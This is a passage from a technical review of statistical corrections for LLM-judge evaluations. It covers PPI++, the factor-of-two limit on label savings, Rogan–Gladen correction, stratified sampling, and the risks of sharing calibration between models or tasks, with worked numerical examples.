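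They also group outputs by the judge's score and correct each group separately. This helped most when there were a few hundred labels and the relationship between the judge's scores and people's scores was curved.

### Constrained maximum likelihood

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to improve on PPI++ by limiting how good or bad the judge could be. Like ordinary maximum likelihood, their method estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together from all the data, but it keeps each error rate within a range calculated from the labelled outputs. By default this range is a 75% credible interval, which has a 75% probability of containing the error rate given the labels and a flat prior. The range narrows as the number of labels grows.

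In the example, the sensitivity would have to be between about 0.86 and 0.93, and the share of bad outputs that the judge passes between 0.25 and 0.36. Without these limits, maximum likelihood estimates them at 0.91 and 0.32, and the true pass rate at 0.512. The first two estimates are already within their limits, so adding the limits leaves the estimated pass rate at 0.512, the same as for PPI++. The limits matter only when the estimates made without them fall outside the allowed ranges, which is more likely when labels are scarce.

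Shen and colleagues' theory covers a simpler case, in which the evaluator fixes the judge's error rates at single values. If those values are right, the estimate is more precise than unconstrained maximum likelihood for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing. If they are wrong, the estimate has a bias that more data will not remove. The constrained method can still have a smaller total error in a small sample, where the gain in precision outweighs the bias, but this advantage disappears as the sample grows. When a model rarely fails, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate affects the estimate most, because nearly all of the outputs are good ones that the judge could wrongly flag.

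The main tests used two real datasets to estimate how often a small model misclassified toxic comments and how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers. Constrained maximum likelihood reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Because this measure squares each error, the typical error fell by less than 5%. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group gave larger reductions, up to about 23% for toxic comments and just over 30% for unsafe answers, with the largest gains when there were few labels.

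In most evaluations, the 9% gain is too small to justify risking bias. The gain from grouping is more useful, and suggests that a single pair of error rates describes these judges poorly. However, the method uses the same labels twice, first to set the limits and then to estimate the true rate. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this reuse.

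## How many human labels can a judge save, and which outputs should be labelled?

A judge saves labels only if its scores predict human scores on individual outputs. As the last section showed, PPI++ with the best weight and plenty of judged outputs gives an estimate whose variance is about 1 − ρ² times that of the human average, where ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so n labels with the judge give about the same variance as n/(1 − ρ²) labels without it.

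In the 200-label example, ρ² is 0.375 and the multiplier is 1.6, so 200 labels and the judge give the same precision as 320 labels alone. Equivalently, 125 labels and the judge give the same precision as 200 labels alone, a saving of 37.5%. Judging more outputs soon adds little. The 200 labels are equivalent to 291 with 1,000 judged outputs and 316 with 10,000, and they can't exceed 320 however many outputs are judged.

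| Correlation ρ | ρ² | 200 labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 220 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 267 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 392 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 1,053 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 2,051 |

Even a correlation of 0.7 doesn't quite double the value of the labels. Large savings require a judge that almost reproduces the human scores.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this limit holds for every unbiased method, not just PPI++, when verdicts are pass/fail and the outputs to label are chosen at random. They also show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed.

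The condition is meant to describe an older judge grading a newer and better model. Suppose the task consists of yes/no questions, and the judge answers each one itself and passes any answer that matches its own. The judge's agreement with the truth then equals its own accuracy, so the condition holds whenever the evaluated model is at least as accurate as the judge.

The limit exists because such a judge raises too many false alarms. For pass/fail verdicts, ρ² is Youden's J multiplied by the difference between the share of failed outputs that are bad and the share of passed outputs that are bad. In the 200-label example, 70 of the 80 failed outputs are bad (0.875), as are 30 of the 120 passed ones (0.25). The difference is 0.625, and multiplying it by a J of 0.6 gives a ρ² of 0.375.

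Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge's verdict is correct on 900 of them. The judge then makes 100 mistakes, the same as the number of bad answers. If it catches 70 bad answers, it misses 30, so its other 70 mistakes are good answers it failed. Half of its 140 fails are therefore wrong. That share is the same however many bad answers it catches, and it is higher for a judge with lower agreement. A failed answer is at most 50% likely to be bad, and since J can't exceed 1, the product can't exceed 0.5. (For a judge worse than chance, the argument works after swapping its passes and fails.) In this example ρ² is 0.29, so 200 labels combined with the judge give an estimate as precise as about 280 labels alone.

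Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict doesn't remove the limit. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar result for PPI++ with recalibrated probabilities. They also show that the limit rises as the judge improves. It is 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, and 10 if it makes a fifth as many.

### Savings on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues calculated the highest multiplier possible with unlimited judge verdicts, for models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they used the judge's own answers in place of the official ones. The multiplier was below 2, often well below, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. It was below 2 even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model to which the theorem's condition need not apply.

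On MT-Bench, GPT-4's preferences were compared with the majority vote of experts for six models. GPT-4's judgments nearly doubled the value of the human labels for some of these models, but didn't fully double it for any. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the strongest model in the comparison couldn't double the value of labels even when judging the weakest.

When Llama 3.1 405B gave each MMLU answer a probability, the multipliers rose for every model it judged. But they stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. The multiplier was just above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge.

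Judges have improved greatly since then, but so have the models they grade. The theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model, so it still applies when a 2026 judge grades a better 2026 model.

### Why high agreement guarantees little

A judge with high agreement can still rank models wrongly. If it agrees with the truth on 90% of outputs, its score for a model can be up to 10 points too high or too low. The errors for two models could go in opposite directions, so only a true gap of more than 20 points would guarantee the right order. Dorner and colleagues point out that leading models often differ by a few points at most, so the guarantee would require agreement above 99% for every model.

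The worst case is a judge that makes the same mistakes as the models it grades. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15 right. When a model and the judge both get a question wrong, they give the same answer, so the judge marks the model correct. The judge therefore gives A 80 + 15 = 95 and B 80 + 5 = 85, while the true scores are 85 for A and 95 for B.

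The effect is also visible in real models, though they overlap less neatly. Llama 3 70B had 79% accuracy on MMLU, yet its answers put the top ten models in a badly distorted order. In another test, a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random produced an almost perfect ranking. The quality of a ranking depends on whether the judge's mistakes favour some models over others.

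Agreement is also a poor guide to savings. If 95% of a model's outputs are good and a judge fails 5% of outputs at random, the judge agrees with people on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them, and its average is exactly right. But its verdicts carry no information about which outputs are good, so ρ is 0 and the judge saves no labels. The evaluator can't rely on the average, because finding out that the bias is zero takes as many labels as measuring the pass rate directly.

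Youden's J is more informative. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a judge better than chance, ρ² lies between 4θ(1 − θ)J² and J, where θ is the true pass rate. In their experiments, ρ² was usually near the lower bound. Because of the θ(1 − θ) term, the same judge tends to save fewer labels when nearly all outputs are good. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 makes 200 labels worth 320 if half the outputs are good, 264 if 90% are, and 236 if 95% are.

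A higher J also doesn't always mean larger savings. In the policy-violation example from the first section, Judge A had a J of 0.61 and Judge B had 0.49, but B flagged far fewer outputs. Calculated from the same counts, ρ² is about 0.18 for both, so they would save about the same number of labels. An evaluator who plans to use PPI++ should compare judges by ρ² on a random sample.

### When a judge can save more

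The limit doesn't apply when grading is much easier than answering, as it often is with a reference answer. The fire-safety judge had the official answers, and its table of verdicts gives a ρ² of 0.57, which makes each label worth 2.3. In the solar-cell test, the agreement reported for Claude Opus 5.5 implies a ρ² of about 0.31 without the reference and 0.96 with it, so the reference would raise the value of each label from about 1.4 labels to nearly 30. Few tasks are as mechanical as matching a number within a stated tolerance, but evaluators who can get reliable references will probably gain more from them than from any choice of statistical method.

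Dorner and colleagues mention two other cases. Some tasks have plenty of data for training a specialised grader, which could be better at grading than the evaluated model is at answering. Many applications also use small models to save money, and a stronger judge can evaluate these models with few labels. They note that the theorem covers any cheap substitute for the desired labels, including crowdworkers. If the workers' majority vote is less accurate than the evaluated model, using that vote can at most double the value of expert labels.

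### Are the labels better used alone?

PPI++ can fall back on the human average by giving the judge no weight, but the Rogan–Gladen correction can't. The threshold of about 0.85 mentioned earlier, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, comes from Lee and colleagues. Its exact value is 1/2 + 1/(2√2), and it is enough only when half the outputs are good. When sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, the correction beats the human labels alone for true pass rates between 17% and 83%. When both are 0.95, the range is 6% to 94%.

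The threshold is connected to the factor-of-two theorem. As λ, the weight on the judge, rises from 0, the variance falls until λ reaches its best value, then rises. At twice the best value, the variance is the same as at λ = 0, so any larger λ is worse than ignoring the judge.

| Method | λ | Beats labels alone when | With half the outputs good and equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1/J | ρ² is above 0.5 | Sensitivity and specificity above 0.854 |
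| PPI | 1 | The best λ is above 0.5 | Both above 0.75 |
| PPI++ | The best λ | ρ² is above 0 | Both above 0.5 |

Rogan–Gladen therefore needs a ρ² above 0.5 to beat a random sample of labels used alone. The theorem rules this out whenever the judge's agreement is no higher than the model's score. In that case, PPI++ still has some advantage in theory, unless errors in the estimated λ cancel it.

The seven judges that fell short of this standard on Chatbot Arena were all tested on comparisons involving one old model, Alpaca-13B, which people preferred 36% of the time, so the result is weak evidence about other pairs. GPT-4.1-mini was one of the seven, but it met the standard on AlpacaEval, where the task was to estimate GPT-4's win rate.

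A noisy correction can also make rankings less accurate. In the Chatbot Arena ranking test from the first section, Lee and colleagues also ranked the six models by corrected scores. The table shows how often each ranking exactly matched the human one.

| Judge | Share of data used as labels | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
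| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

With 10% of the data labelled, the correction improved the rankings from the two judges whose raw rankings were poor, but it made GPT-4.1's rankings, which were already mostly right, much worse. The correction improved GPT-4.1's rankings only with more labels. GPT-4.1's raw score is lower in the last row because fewer outputs were left for testing. The table omits rankings based on the labels alone, which might have been as good as the corrected ones.

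### Splitting labels between good and bad outputs

An evaluator using Rogan–Gladen can choose how many good and how many bad outputs to include in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues show that, for an accurate judge, the interval is shortest when

m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)]

where m0 and m1 are the numbers of bad and good outputs, p is the raw judge score, and q0 and q1 are the specificity and sensitivity. The rule puts more labels where the judge makes more mistakes and where the test set has more outputs. Since the error rates are unknown at the start, the evaluator first labels a pilot set, for example ten outputs of each kind, and uses it to divide the remaining budget.

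Suppose 90% of a model's outputs are good, and the judge has the usual sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7, so p is 0.84. With 200 labels, the rule assigns about 50 to bad outputs and 150 to good ones. This lowers the standard error from 0.046 for an equal split to 0.038. But calibrating the judge with a random sample of 200 outputs, about 20 of them bad, also gives 0.038. Averaging the human labels in that sample, without using the judge, gives 0.021.

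The rule is therefore useful mainly to someone who already has outputs known to be good or bad. Finding 50 bad outputs from this model would require labelling about 500 at random, and the average of those 500 labels would have a standard error of only 0.013.

### Stratified sampling

A single ρ² can hide large differences between types of question. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez et al., 2024) gives the example of a judge that can easily tell whether an answer names the right capital of France but struggles to assess advice on the best way to cook a hamburger. PPI++ would give the judge's verdicts on both questions the same weight.

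Stratified PPI divides the outputs into groups, or strata, before labelling. The evaluator labels a random sample from each group, finds the best λ for that group, and calculates its PPI++ estimate. The final estimate is the average of these, weighted by each group's share of all outputs. Fisch and colleagues show that when estimating an average from large samples, the stratified estimate's variance is no higher than that of ordinary PPI++, even without optimizing how the labels are split among the groups.

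Suppose half the outputs answer factual questions, half answer open-ended ones, and half of each group are good. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95 on the factual questions and 0.60 on the open-ended ones. The evaluator has 200 human labels and many judge verdicts.

| Method | Labels: factual / open-ended | Equivalent number of labels without the judge |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | Random, about 100 / 100 | 287 |
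| Stratified PPI, equal division | 100 / 100 | 348 |
| Stratified PPI, best division | 62 / 138 | 399 |

Stratifying lets the evaluator rely heavily on the judge for factual questions, where ρ² is 0.81, and very little for open-ended ones, where it is 0.04. The best way to divide the labels follows an old rule from survey statistics, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the error that remains after using the judge. Fisch and colleagues derive a rule of this kind, but it depends on quantities the evaluator must estimate in advance.

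The groups in this example differ greatly, and real groups may differ less. Dorner and colleagues treated the 57 MMLU subjects as strata and calculated the multiplier within each. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the multiplier was below 2 in every subject, though in most subjects it was higher than the overall figure. When the stronger models judged GPT-4, the multiplier exceeded 2 in 6 subjects with Claude as the judge and in 1 with Llama 3.1 405B. These figures exclude any gain that stratifying would bring without a judge.

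### Labelling the outputs the judge is unsure about

Active sampling extends this idea to individual outputs. Fisch and colleagues describe an earlier method that gives an output a higher chance of being labelled when the judge is less confident about it. The method corrects for this uneven sampling by weighting each labelled output in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so the evaluator has to set and record those chances in advance.

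To see how the correction works, suppose a judge has only two levels of confidence. It grades 10,000 outputs and passes 62% of them. Its confidence is high for 8,000 outputs and low for 2,000. People label a random 120 of the high-confidence outputs (1.5%) and 80 of the low-confidence ones (4%).

- Each labelled output in the confident group stands for about 67 outputs. The judge wrongly passed 6 of the 120, which represents 400 wrong passes.
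- Each labelled output in the unsure group stands for 25. The judge wrongly passed 24 of the 80 and wrongly failed 8, a net 16, which also represents 400.

The judge therefore passed about 800 too many, and the corrected pass rate is 62% − 8% = 54%. Ignoring the weights would mean subtracting 11 points, for the net 22 errors in 200 labels, and reporting 51%. With these error rates, the variance of the weighted estimate is about a quarter lower than that of PPI with 200 labels chosen uniformly at random.

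The confident outputs can't be skipped. If people labelled only the unsure group, they would never see half of the net error, and no weighting could recover it. Nor should their chance of selection be tiny, because each mistake found there would then move the estimate a long way. Judges are often overconfident, so mistakes in the "confident" group are common enough to matter. (Sending uncertain cases to people so that they can fix individual verdicts is a different use of confidence, and doesn't by itself give a fair estimate of the average.)

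### Deciding how many labels to buy

To estimate a pass rate to within h with 95% confidence, an evaluator with plenty of judge verdicts needs about

m = 1.96² × θ(1 − θ) × (1 − ρ²)/h²

labels. If θ is near 0.5 and h is 5 points, this comes to 384 labels without a judge and 240 with the judge from the 200-label example.

ρ² is unknown until people have labelled some outputs. A pilot of 50 labels that showed a ρ² of 0.375 would be compatible with true values from roughly 0.16 to 0.58, which would require about 320 and 160 labels respectively. It is safer to plan for the low end of the ρ² range.

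Comparing two models requires a power analysis to estimate how many prompts people must label. Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that exists, and 80% is a common target. Suppose people would give two models different verdicts on 30% of prompts, and one model is truly 5 points better. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 736 labelled prompts to reach 80% power. A judge whose ρ² for the *differences* between the models is 0.155 would reduce that to about 622. If the gap were 10 points, 179 labelled prompts would be enough without a judge.

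The evaluator can often save more labels by labelling both models' outputs on the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for every model, and comparing the two models' scores prompt by prompt removes that shared variation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured this on six sets of machine translations with human ratings. Using different inputs for the two systems raised the average variance by 16% to 181% with human ratings alone, and by 11% to 167% with PPI.

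With very few labels, the usual test also finds too many false differences. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with 20 labelled inputs, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate produced false positives 10.4% of the time with normally distributed scores and 12.3% with more extreme values. Most of the problem came from estimating the judge's variance and its covariance with the human labels from so little data. They propose a permutation test that, for each input, randomly reverses the signs of the human and judge differences together, then checks how often the reshuffled data give a result as large as the real one. This kept false positives close to 5% but slightly reduced the test's power. The permutation test assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

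### The Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio

Gao and colleagues use the relationship between correlation and savings to score automatic metrics, including LLM judges. For each pair of translation systems, they calculate the difference in human ratings and the difference in metric scores on every input, then square the correlation between the two sets of differences. The Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio (PPSR) is the average of these squared correlations over all pairs. A PPSR of 0.4 means that an evaluator who adds the metric to PPI++ needs about 40% fewer labelled inputs to compare two systems equally well.

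They calculated it for 25 to 35 metrics on each of six datasets from WMT, an annual machine translation conference. MetricX and the COMET family are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. GEMBA prompts an LLM to assess a translation, and BLEU counts the word sequences it shares with a reference translation.

| Dataset | Best metric | Its PPSR | GEMBA | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
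| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 0.155 | – | 0.013 |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 0.135 | – | 0.014 |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 0.093 | – | 0.005 |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 0.186 | 0.090 | 0.003 |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 0.101 | 0.062 | 0.016 |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 0.124 | 0.069 | 0.043 |

The best metrics would save only 9% to 19% of the labels, and the LLM judges 6% to 9%. These metrics date from 2024 or earlier and were tested on one task, so a current judge might do better. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the savings are real by using resampling to count how many labels each metric saved in reaching 80% power. These counts had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with PPSR. The metrics saved few labels when people already needed only a few to tell two systems apart.

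The figures are low partly because comparing two systems is harder for a metric than scoring one. On English–German, the leading MetricX model had an average correlation of 0.54 with human ratings of a single system's translations, which would correspond to a saving of at least 29%. For differences between systems, the saving was 15.5%. The leading metric showed a similar drop on every dataset except English–Chinese.

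The usual way of choosing a metric, by how well its average scores for whole systems correlate with the human averages, doesn't reveal this. On Japanese–English, the metric XLsim had the highest correlation, 0.987, but its PPSR was 0.056, little more than half that of CometKiwi-XXL.

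## When does a correction stop holding for new models or new data?

The savings in the last section require people to label a random sample of the outputs being scored. Evaluators often reuse old labels instead, because new models and data keep arriving and fresh labels are expensive. Whether the old labels still work depends on what has changed. Sometimes only the share of good outputs has changed, but sometimes the judge's error rates have too.

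### A different share of good outputs

Suppose an evaluator tested the judge on a set in which half the outputs were good and measured a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The judge passed 60% of that set. If 70% of the new outputs are good and the error rates stay the same, the judge passes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72% of the new outputs.

| Method | Calculation | Estimate (true rate 70%) |
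|---|---|---|
| Old labels alone | 0.50 | 50% |
| PPI++ with λ = 0.625 | 0.50 + 0.625 × (0.72 − 0.60) | 57.5% |
| PPI | 0.50 + (0.72 − 0.60) | 62% |
| Rogan–Gladen | (0.72 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 | 70% |

The share of good outputs rose by 20 points, but the judge's pass rate rose by only 12, because Youden's J is 0.6. Rogan–Gladen divides the 12 points by J and recovers all 20. PPI adds the 12 points without dividing by J. PPI++ adds even less, because its weight was chosen for a random sample, and its estimate is 57.5%. Isotonic rescaling gives the same estimate. The uncorrected pass rate of 72% is closer to the truth than PPI, PPI++ or isotonic rescaling, but only because this judge's mistakes nearly cancel out at that pass rate.

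Lee and colleagues simulated the reverse case, holding the true share of good outputs at 50% in the test set and varying it from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout. With this judge, the PPI estimate would move from 40% to 60% as the calibration set changed.

Some researchers argue that a judge's error rates should often carry over from the calibration set to new answers, because the same judge grades both with the same prompt. They also acknowledge that the length or style of an answer could affect the judge. For example, suppose sensitivity is 0.9 for all answers, but specificity is 0.9 for short answers and 0.5 for long ones. If the calibration set has equal numbers of short and long bad answers, its average specificity is 0.7. Now suppose a new model writes long answers 90% of the time, and half of its answers at each length are good. The judge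 passes 68% of them, and the Rogan–Gladen correction lowers this to 63%, but the true rate is 50%.

Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group, and combining the results. In the example, this gives 50% for both groups. But the evaluator has to know which feature matters and have enough labels in each group. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* lists error rates that vary with the input as a problem for future work.

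### Sharing calibration between models

Shared calibration corrects one model's score using the judge's error rates measured on another model's outputs. This halves the labels needed to compare two models. Fiedler examines what happens when the judge's error rates differ between the models.

Suppose people have labelled the outputs of model B, and the evaluator uses the resulting error rates to correct the score of model A. In large samples, this adds an error of

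[θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0] / J

where θ is A's true pass rate, Δq1 and Δq0 are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on A minus those on B, and J is the judge's Youden's J on B. The top of the fraction is the difference between A's actual raw score and the one that B's error rates would predict. Rogan–Gladen divides the raw score by J, so it divides this difference by J too. If 70% of A's outputs are good and the judge's sensitivity is 5 points lower on A than on B, the top is −0.035. The corrected score is then about 6 points too low if J is 0.6, and 35 points too low if J is 0.1.

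PPI++ has the same problem if it reuses B's labels. Fiedler shows that it is then unbiased only when λ = 1/J, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

When two models' scores are corrected with the same sensitivity and specificity, the difference between the corrected scores is the raw difference divided by J (sensitivity + specificity − 1). J is positive for any judge better than chance, so shared calibration never changes which model is ahead. If the raw scores rank the models in the wrong order, the correction widens the gap between them.

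Fiedler simulated two models with a true gap of 5 points. When J was 5 points higher for one model than for the other, intervals from shared calibration contained the true gap too rarely, even with a moderately good judge, and became less reliable as J fell. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, shared calibration was more biased than the raw scores. Using separate labels for each model removed much of the bias from Rogan–Gladen but left a large variance. PPI++ with separate labels had close to the right coverage throughout. However, the simulations favoured separate correction because they satisfied all of its assumptions.

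### The MMLU-Pro study

Fiedler then tested the methods on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro answered by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge read a model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the answer key. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

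Shared calibration used the labels for Qwen's answers to correct both models. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. The gaps in the table are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen | True gap | Raw scores | Shared Rogan–Gladen | PPI++, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | +0.149 |
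| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | +0.137 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.009 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 |
| Law, Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 | +0.011 |
| Law, Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 | 0.49 | +0.026 | −0.040 | −0.081 | +0.010 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 | +0.044 |
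| Engineering, Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.43 | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.029 | +0.055 |

Shared calibration was further from the truth than the raw scores in all eight comparisons. In biology, Gemma 3 was slightly better, but with Mistral Large as the judge, shared calibration gave a 95% interval for the difference of −0.49 to −0.19. An evaluator would have confidently reported that Gemma 3 was much worse. Rogan–Gladen with separate labels for each model avoided that mistake, but even with twice as many labels, its interval of −0.64 to +0.53 was too wide to show which model was better.

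In two comparisons, the raw scores gave almost exactly the right difference between the models, but only by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large rated the two models 72% and 70% accurate, when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The two errors were nearly equal, so they cancelled out when one score was subtracted from the other.

PPI++ was closer than the raw scores in the other six comparisons. In biology, its estimate of the gap had the right direction but was about three times too large. Fiedler takes this as a sign that no method can be trusted with such a poor judge. Chance probably played a part too. With a J of 0.09, PPI++ gives the judge a weight below 0.1, so its estimate of 0.81 for Gemma 3 is close to the share of calibration questions that Gemma 3 got right. Gemma 3's accuracy on the test questions was 0.77. The estimates for both judges come from the same random split of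 the questions, so their agreement is weak evidence of a fault in the method.

The very low J may also reflect the task more than the judges. The judges assessed reasoning, while the answer key recorded only whether the final letter was right. When a model guessed correctly after poor or missing reasoning, a judge that failed the answer was marked wrong. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B had sensitivities of 0.988 and 0.975 on Qwen's biology answers, but both had a sensitivity of 0.746 on Gemma 3's, which suggests that something about Gemma 3's answers caused the difference. The warning about shared calibration still holds, because an evaluator who had labelled only Qwen's answers would not have known that the judges were less sensitive on Gemma 3's.

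*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of whether models resist attacks, where judges validated on one model's outputs do worse on other models' outputs.

### Checks before sharing, and their limits

Fiedler recommends checking whether J is high enough for a stable correction and whether ΔJ, the difference in J between the two models, is close to zero. In biology, the 95% intervals for ΔJ were far from zero for both judges, so the second check would have given a clear warning.

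In maths, the interval for ΔJ included zero for both judges, so the check flagged no problem, yet shared calibration still produced a gap that didn't exist. Fiedler therefore treats the checks only as warnings and sets no value of J or ΔJ at which a comparison becomes safe.

ΔJ adds the changes in sensitivity and specificity together, so it can miss a problem when they offset each other. If sensitivity is 10 points higher on one model and specificity is 10 points lower, ΔJ is zero, but both changes push the raw score up. Something close to this happened in engineering with Mistral Large as the judge. Specificity was 0.64 on Gemma 3 and 0.80 on Qwen, while sensitivity was slightly higher on Gemma 3. The interval for ΔJ included zero, but the interval for the difference in specificity didn't. In maths with the same judge, the difference in sensitivity was also clearly not zero. Comparing sensitivity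 and specificity separately would have caught both cases.

The checks also need labelled outputs from every model, which cancels much of the labelling that sharing was meant to save. Each maths comparison had about 430 labelled answers per model, and with Mistral Large the interval for ΔJ still ran from −0.25 to +0.02. An evaluator with enough labels to show that sharing is safe will usually have enough to correct each model separately. Sharing makes more sense when many later evaluations will use the same judge and models. Finally, the checks can't detect a mismatch between a model's labelled outputs and its outputs in the test set.

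Fiedler proposes seven rules for reporting results from an LLM judge:

1. State what the score estimates and whether it is raw or corrected, and name the correction.
2. Treat scoring one model and comparing two as different tasks.
3. State whether the models share calibration labels and how many labels there are, and justify any sharing.
4. Give confidence intervals and explain which sources of randomness they cover. When comparing models, keep their answers to the same question together.
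5. Report sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
6. For comparisons, report ΔJ with an interval.
7. If these figures look bad, make a weaker claim. Don't pick the method that gives the most favourable result.

The examples above suggest applying the fifth rule to each model separately.

### Moving to a new task

The judge's errors can also change when the questions do. Afrin and Shihab used labels from one task to rescale judges' stated probabilities, then applied the same rescaling to another task. Their eight tasks included mathematics, coding and summarisation. They compared temperature scaling, which uses one number to control how extreme the probabilities are, with Platt scaling, which also shifts them up or down.

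The main experiment used eight small judges, whose Brier scores averaged 0.414 before rescaling. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the result (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), so lower is better.

| Method | Labels | Average change in Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24 from another task | −0.147 | 13% |
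| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 24 from another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Sixteen labels from the new task were more useful than 24 from another one. The 34% and 9% contrasted in the paper's abstract reflect different methods as well as different labels. With temperature scaling alone, new labels helped only slightly. They mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge tested. Platt scaling fitted to labels from another task raised its Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted to 16 new labels lowered it by the same amount.

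A change in the share of correct answers is a poor predictor of whether rescaling will fail. Its correlation with the effect of Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Measuring the change also requires labels from the new task, which Afrin and Shihab conclude are better used for rescaling.

They also prove that no method can guarantee good calibration on a new task from unlabelled outputs unless the evaluator assumes something about how the tasks are related. Suppose the judge gives every output on the new task the same score. The unlabelled data would look the same whether 25% or 75% of the outputs were correct, so any probability the method assigns will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases.

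### Removing a bias without labels

Corrections to pairwise comparisons have a similar limit. Many LLM judges prefer longer answers, and some evaluators try to estimate that preference from the judge's verdicts and subtract it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that verdicts alone aren't enough to determine how strong the preference is.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a quality score and predicts the winner of a comparison from the difference between the two scores. One version adds a bonus c for long answers. A long answer with a quality of 2 and a bonus of 1 then has the same total score, 3, as one with a quality of 3 and no bonus. The model predicts the same probabilities for every comparison in both cases, so no number of comparisons can distinguish a judge that is biased towards long answers from one that is right to prefer them. Comparisons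 can reveal position bias, because the judge can see the same pair in both orders.

Software that fits such a model still produces an estimate of c because it starts from the assumption that quality is unrelated to length. It then attributes any link between length and the judge's preferences to bias. Xu and colleagues tested this correction in settings where the assumption was true and settings where it was false.

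| Test | Is length related to quality? | Share of top answers found, raw | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed answers, Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Constructed answers, GPT-4o-mini | No | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Constructed answers, GPT-5.1 | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SummEval summaries | Yes | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar chatbot answers | Yes | 0.58 | 0.52 |

In the constructed tests, the long answers contained the same number of statements as the short ones, plus empty phrases. Removing the preference for length helped the cheaper judges find the best five of 30 answers, while most of the stronger judges already found all five. In SummEval, people rated longer summaries higher, possibly because they covered more of the article, so the correction took away credit that those summaries deserved. In simulations, the correction began to do harm when the correlation between length and quality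 reached between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the settings.

A few trusted labels can show whether a correction helps or harms. Xu and colleagues propose a gate that turns the correction on only if the corrected scores agree with a small set of labelled pairs at least as well as the raw scores do. With ten or more labelled pairs, the gate never turned on a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. Those trials reused 60 groups of answers, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. The gate turned on a useful correction only 34% of the time with ten labelled pairs, and 59% with 40.

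The other solution is to write a short and a long version of each answer with the same content. The two versions have the same quality, so the judge's preference between them measures c directly. TraceJudgeBench uses the same principle in its pairs with and without citations. This design requires control over how the answers are written, and the long versions must add no content. A judge may also react differently to artificial padding than to the length of ordinary answers.

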